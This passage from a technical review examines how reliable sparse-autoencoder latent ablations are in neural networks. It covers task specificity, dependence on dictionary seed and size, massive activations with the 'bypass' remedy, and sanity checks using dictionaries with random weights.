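1. For each of 1,000 prompts, they estimated every latent's effect with integrated gradients and kept the top 10% of the latents that received a score.
2. They collected the latents that made this selection on at least half of a task's prompts.
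3. They set this shared set to zero on 200 new prompts and measured accuracy.
4. They repeated the ablation with a random set of the same size, and with the shared sets of the other five tasks.

*Reuse* is the average share of a single prompt's selection that belongs to the shared set. *Necessity* compares the shared set with the random one:

(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the shared set) / accuracy of the intact model

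The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when its own shared set is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's set is removed. In the latent experiments, the gap is given as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

| Unit | Average reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91% to 100% on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
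| Latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but removing one task's set harms other tasks just as much. Latents and neurons are far more specific to a task but recur far less consistently across prompts. The shared sets of latents average 226 members, compared with 2,242 for neurons.

On four tasks, the necessity of the latents was between 0.57 and 0.75. Ablating a task's own set of latents eliminated the model's accuracy on addition and reduced it by 55% to 72% on the color question and the two science sets. But ablating another task's set also reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26% to 31%. A large drop after a joint ablation is therefore weak evidence that the latents serve the tested task in particular, unless the experimenter also ablates influential latents from elsewhere for comparison.

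The random sets are a less demanding control. A latent could be included if it had a score on just one prompt, so many may have been inactive on the test prompts. Still, ablating a random set sometimes lowered accuracy. Accuracy on addition fell to zero when its own set was ablated, so a necessity of at most 0.75 implies that ablating the random set removed at least a quarter of the original accuracy.

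On the other two tasks, necessity was close to zero. Before any ablation, the model answered only 51% of the true/false expressions correctly, so it had no real ability to lose. On the task of naming the recipient, removing the 256 shared latents left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top 10% of latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

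That is plausible, but the two removals aren't directly comparable. Across the tasks, between 10,700 and 31,100 latents were scored on each prompt, so the top 10% is over 1,000 latents, several times the size of the shared set. The paper gives no result for random removals of that size on this task. It also reports accuracy, the coarser measure, for one removal and log-probability for the other. The frozen error terms may also have helped, since they come from the intact prompt and account for up to 53% of the activations' variance on these tasks. But they can't have supplied the name by themselves, or the larger removal would have done little harm.

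A second attribution method gave broadly similar results. The researchers' conclusions also held when they used mean ablation on neurons and larger components, but they don't report that check for latents. The latent results cover one small model and short answers, so they may not extend to larger models or longer tasks.

Most of the latents selected for one prompt are selected for fewer than half of the task's prompts, so averaging a single ablation's effect over the whole task can understate the importance of latents that are essential for a few prompts.

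## Whether the result depends on the dictionary

Ablating a latent subtracts a vector from the activation. The model's response to that subtraction is a property of the model, but the vector comes from the dictionary. If another dictionary trained on the same layer would contain different vectors, a large effect may reflect one training run more than the model. Dictionary training starts from random weights set by a *seed*. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that dictionaries trained on the same Llama-3-8B activations with different seeds shared only about 30% of their latents.

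### Three exact reconstructions of one activation

Delisle and Tan prove that if activations vary along a single direction, infinitely many TopK dictionaries can reconstruct them perfectly. For example, each dictionary below reconstructs the activation (12, 0, 0) with no error.

| Dictionary | Active latents | After removing the first latent | After removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with value 10 | (6, −8, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
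| B | (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), each with value 10 | (6, 0, −8) | (0, 0, 0) |
| C | (1, 0, 0) with value 12 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

In dictionary A, the two latents' contributions to the second coordinate cancel, so that coordinate is zero on this text. Removing one of the latents changes it to −8. If the later layers respond only to the second coordinate, ablating a latent from A has a large effect, while ablating one from B or C has none, even though the model is the same in all three cases. Ablating both of A's latents together also has no effect.

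TopK training does not favour any of these dictionaries, as long as k is at least 2, because it does not penalise the size of the latent values. An L1 penalty favours C, because the values add up to only 12 in C but 20 in A and B.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Dictionaries of different sizes also divide activations differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary would find the model's *canonical* units, meaning a unique, complete set of units that can't be split further.

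"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" first tests whether small dictionaries are complete by adding latents from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one. Latents with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. A dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 such latents when compared with a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Ablating every latent in the smaller dictionary would therefore not test "make sure" separately.

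To test whether the latents of a large dictionary can be split, the researchers trained a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the first. The second dictionary represented each of the 49,152 directions with about four of its 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so many latents may also contain something that none of the parts captures.

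Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why large dictionaries combine properties. Three colours and three shapes need six latents if each property has its own, and two of them fire on every input. A dictionary with nine latents, one per combination, needs only one active latent per input, which training for sparsity rewards. The choice of dictionary changes what an ablation measures. If a later neuron adds 1 to a logit whenever the input is blue, ablating the blue latent in the six-latent dictionary removes that effect for all blue inputs, while ablating one of the blue latents in the nine-latent dictionary removes it for only one shape.

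| Latent removed | Effect on a blue square | Effect on a blue circle | Average over the three blue shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" (small dictionary) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "Blue square" (large dictionary) | −1 | 0 | −0.33 |

Both results are correct, but the model does not treat blue squares as a unit, and a large effect from ablating the "blue square" latent would not be evidence that it does. The model does depend on the blue direction when it processes blue squares, and that conclusion holds whichever dictionary is used.

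Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task, but they don't offer a method for choosing. Their experiments cover two small models and leave out very large dictionaries. They don't ablate latents in the language model, so the consequence for ablation is inferred from how the latents overlap.

### The same ablation with another seed

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* directly tests whether ablating matched latents from two dictionaries has the same effect. It uses DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn an image into a set of vectors, mostly one per patch. In each of three settings, the researcher trained five ReLU dictionaries from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each, and matched every sampled latent to one in each of the other four dictionaries, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. The matching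 is one-to-one and maximizes the total cosine similarity between partners' decoder directions.

Let δ be the change in the network's output when the first latent is ablated, and δ′ the change when its match is ablated. The *output error* of the pair is

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over 500 images that the dictionaries had not seen. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match with the same effect at half the size scores exactly 0.25, and a match with no effect scores 1.

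| Setting | Latents per dictionary | Pairs that pass | Sampled latents that pass in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

Moving the limit from 0.25 changes these shares but not the order of the settings. At 0.5, for example, 16% of pairs pass in the first setting and 75% in the last.

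Pairs are very unlikely to pass by chance. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second dictionary had random decoder directions that were fixed during training. None passed when the researcher shuffled the matches among trained latents either.

Similar directions are not enough for a pair to pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosine similarities above 0.7 for both their encoder weights and their decoder directions still failed. The researcher explains this with the error at the edited layer, before any later layer runs. If c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ the similarity of the two latents' values across tokens, and r the ratio of their overall sizes, that error is

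1 + r² − 2rcρ

Two latents of equal size with c = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8 write in nearly the same direction but fire on somewhat different tokens. Their error is 0.56, far above the limit.

One latent in the first dictionary might correspond to several in the second, as feature splitting would predict. To test this, the researcher replaced the single matching latent with a combination, either by adding as many as eight latents one at a time or by fitting a weighted sum of the whole dictionary. Neither method raised the number of passing pairs much. At layer 6, it stayed at 304 with the first method and rose to 345 with the second. In the last setting, it rose from 1,790 to 1,795 with the first and 1,852 with the second. Splitting into a few latents therefore can't explain most of the failures.

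The error at the edited layer predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 pairs per setting. At layer 6, measuring it takes about a hundredth of the extra computing time that the full test takes. For one pair, though, the later layers amplified a small difference, from an error of 0.178 at the edited layer to 0.451 at the output on a fresh set of images.

A claim about a single latent should therefore be treated as a claim about the network only if it still holds when the dictionary is retrained. How often such claims would hold after retraining in a language model is uncertain. The dictionaries at layer 6 averaged 552 active latents per token, compared with 76 in the last setting, so the differences between settings may come from density as much as depth.

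### Massive activations

In most of the models they tested, Delisle and Tan found that the latents with the largest ablation effects recur less reliably across dictionaries than other latents, even though the model seems to depend on them most. The cause is *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, such as the first token of a text. Early MLP layers write them, and attention heads in later layers use them to direct attention to those tokens. They can put nearly all the variance of a layer's activations along one direction, the first principal component.

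Delisle and Tan studied nearly the situation in the example above. They trained TopK dictionaries on the middle layer of ten models and ranked the latents by how much zeroing each one raised the loss. They counted a latent as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent in a dictionary trained from another seed. The table gives the share that recur.

| Model | Variance along the main direction | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50 without aligned latents | Top 50 with bypass |
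|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 47% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 62% | 4% | 96% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 49% | 13% | 87% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58% | 87% | 96% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58% | 92% | 92% | 94.5% |

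In the most affected models, most of the top-ranked latents are what Delisle and Tan call *tiles*. Each tile points partly along the main direction, and several together reconstruct it, as the pairs in dictionaries A and B do. Tiles are only about 1% of a dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them recur.

To see why removing a tile raises the loss so much, Delisle and Tan applied the partial removals described earlier to one top-50 latent at a time. The parallel part of a latent's contribution lies along the main direction, and the orthogonal part is the rest. The table gives the increases in loss, summed over the 50 latents, in nats per prediction.

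| Model | Whole | Parallel part | Orthogonal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.83 | 0.06 | 4.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.68 | 0.56 | 2.35 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.99 | 0.69 | 1.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.79 | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, all 50 removed together | 5.65 | 4.43 | 1.98 |

Most of the damage comes from removing the orthogonal part, which leaves the reconstruction of the main direction intact. This alone doesn't prove that the ablation disrupts a cancellation, because Gemma-2-2B shows the same pattern and its top latents are mostly ordinary ones that point away from the main direction.

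The last row, from the joint ablation in Qwen, is better evidence. When all 50 latents are removed, the orthogonal damage falls from 5.07 to 1.98 and the parallel damage rises from 0.28 to 4.43, as expected if the orthogonal parts had been cancelling each other. Delisle and Tan also measured the cancellation in the activations. For a larger group of Qwen latents aligned with the main direction, the squared lengths of the separate orthogonal parts added up to 457 times the squared length of their sum. The ratio was 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B and close to 1 in random groups.

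When several latents tile a region of activation space, ablating one has a large effect, mostly because the model responds to a vector that the other latents normally cancel. A dictionary trained with another seed tiles the region with different latents, so ablating one leaves a different vector.

### Removing the main direction first

Delisle and Tan's remedy, the *bypass*, removes the main direction from an activation before the dictionary encodes it. If v is that direction and x an activation with the average subtracted, they train the dictionary on x − (v · x)v and add (v · x)v back to its reconstruction. The dictionary then doesn't have to represent the main direction, and the top 50 latents mostly recur. The bypass also lowered the reconstruction error outside the main direction, by 34% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 5% in the other models.

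For an existing dictionary, one can exclude from the ranking any latent whose direction has a squared cosine similarity of 0.01 or more with v. This removes at most 4% of the latents and works about as well. It lowered the average effect of a top-50 latent from 0.097 to 0.013 nats in GPT-2 but only from 0.018 to 0.015 in Gemma-2-9B, which shows how much the tiles had inflated each ranking.

Latents chosen after the correction also seem to have more specific effects. Delisle and Tan picked five latents from each top 50 and replaced their values with those from a sentence with a different subject, to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen with the original ranking, but it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively, when they excluded aligned latents.

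Neither method makes whole dictionaries agree. With the bypass, between 44% and 68% of all latents recur, about the same as before. The methods also don't test how much the model depends on the massive activations themselves, because the bypass leaves them out of every ablation.

Setting latents to zero could have caused the instability, so Delisle and Tan repeated the ranking with other replacement values. The table gives, without the bypass, the share of the top 50 latents that recur.

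| Model | Zero | Mean | Resampled at every token | Resampled only where the latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 4% | 4% | 83% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% | 2% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 6% | 0% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 39.5% | 8% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 86.5% | 73% | 90% |

Mean ablation and resampling at every token don't help. Resampling only where the latent fires helps a great deal in GPT-2 and Llama, and much less in Pythia-1.4B. A likely reason is that a tile with another of its usual values still cancels most of what the other tiles add, so it no longer ranks near the top. (For all these models except GPT-2, the resampling columns cover only a subset of latents.)

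The training objective matters as well. In every model in the first table, 95% to 100% of the top-50 latents recurred in ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. Adding a similar penalty to TopK in GPT-2 raised the share from 6% to 95% with almost no change in reconstruction. But agreement between seeds can also come from a shared training recipe. In GPT-2, the penalty increased the number of partly aligned latents from 65 to about 1,300 per dictionary, and these latents still made up 73% of the top 50. Dictionaries trained from different seeds now divided the main direction in the same way, but this doesn't show that the model divides it that way.

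Many published dictionaries may be less affected. In GemmaScope, LlamaScope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the share of variance left unexplained was nearly the same whether or not the main direction was counted. For the GPT-2 dictionaries, this is largely because OpenAI rescaled each activation before encoding it. Delisle and Tan didn't check whether those dictionaries give stable ablation rankings. The problem also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the main direction accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 recur without any correction.

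### Dictionaries with random parts

If a dictionary with random directions passed the same tests as a trained one, we would learn little from those tests about what training had found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B while holding some of their weights at or near random values. Their causal test tried to change one fact about a city, such as the country Paris is in. Rather than ablating single latents, they trained a mask to select latents and copied in the values from another city, such as Tokyo. The score averages how often the country changes and how often other facts, such as the language, stay the same. The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12.

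| Dictionary | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random start | 79% | 0.73 |
| Encoder weights frozen at random values | 48% | 0.64 |
| Decoder directions frozen at random values | 57% | 0.55 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained dictionaries and that current tests can't establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful latents. The editing results support this less clearly than the summary suggests. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every other fact, and the dictionary with fully random directions scores barely higher. At layer 19, every dictionary, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test can't distinguish them.

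The "nearly random" dictionary that does match the trained one isn't very random, and it may have learned a good deal. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They built activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare, and trained four kinds of dictionary on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. Ablating a latent in such a dictionary would often remove a mixture of true directions, so a large effect would show that something in the mixture matters but not which part.

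The benchmarks may be part of the problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of dictionary tests and found that two should not be used and that the others are noisier than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders.

Labels are weaker evidence than ablations here, because dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights had latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which extended Bricken and colleagues' shuffled-weight control to several model sizes and layers.

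The editing test also provides little evidence about single latents, because its mask can combine many of them. With 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, even an arbitrary dictionary can approximate a wide range of edits. A closer control for single-latent ablation would be to train a dictionary with frozen random directions on the same layer and ablate its latents one at a time. If ablating its strongest latents raised the loss as much as ablating those of the dictionary with learned directions, the size of an effect would not be evidence that training had found a direction the model uses.
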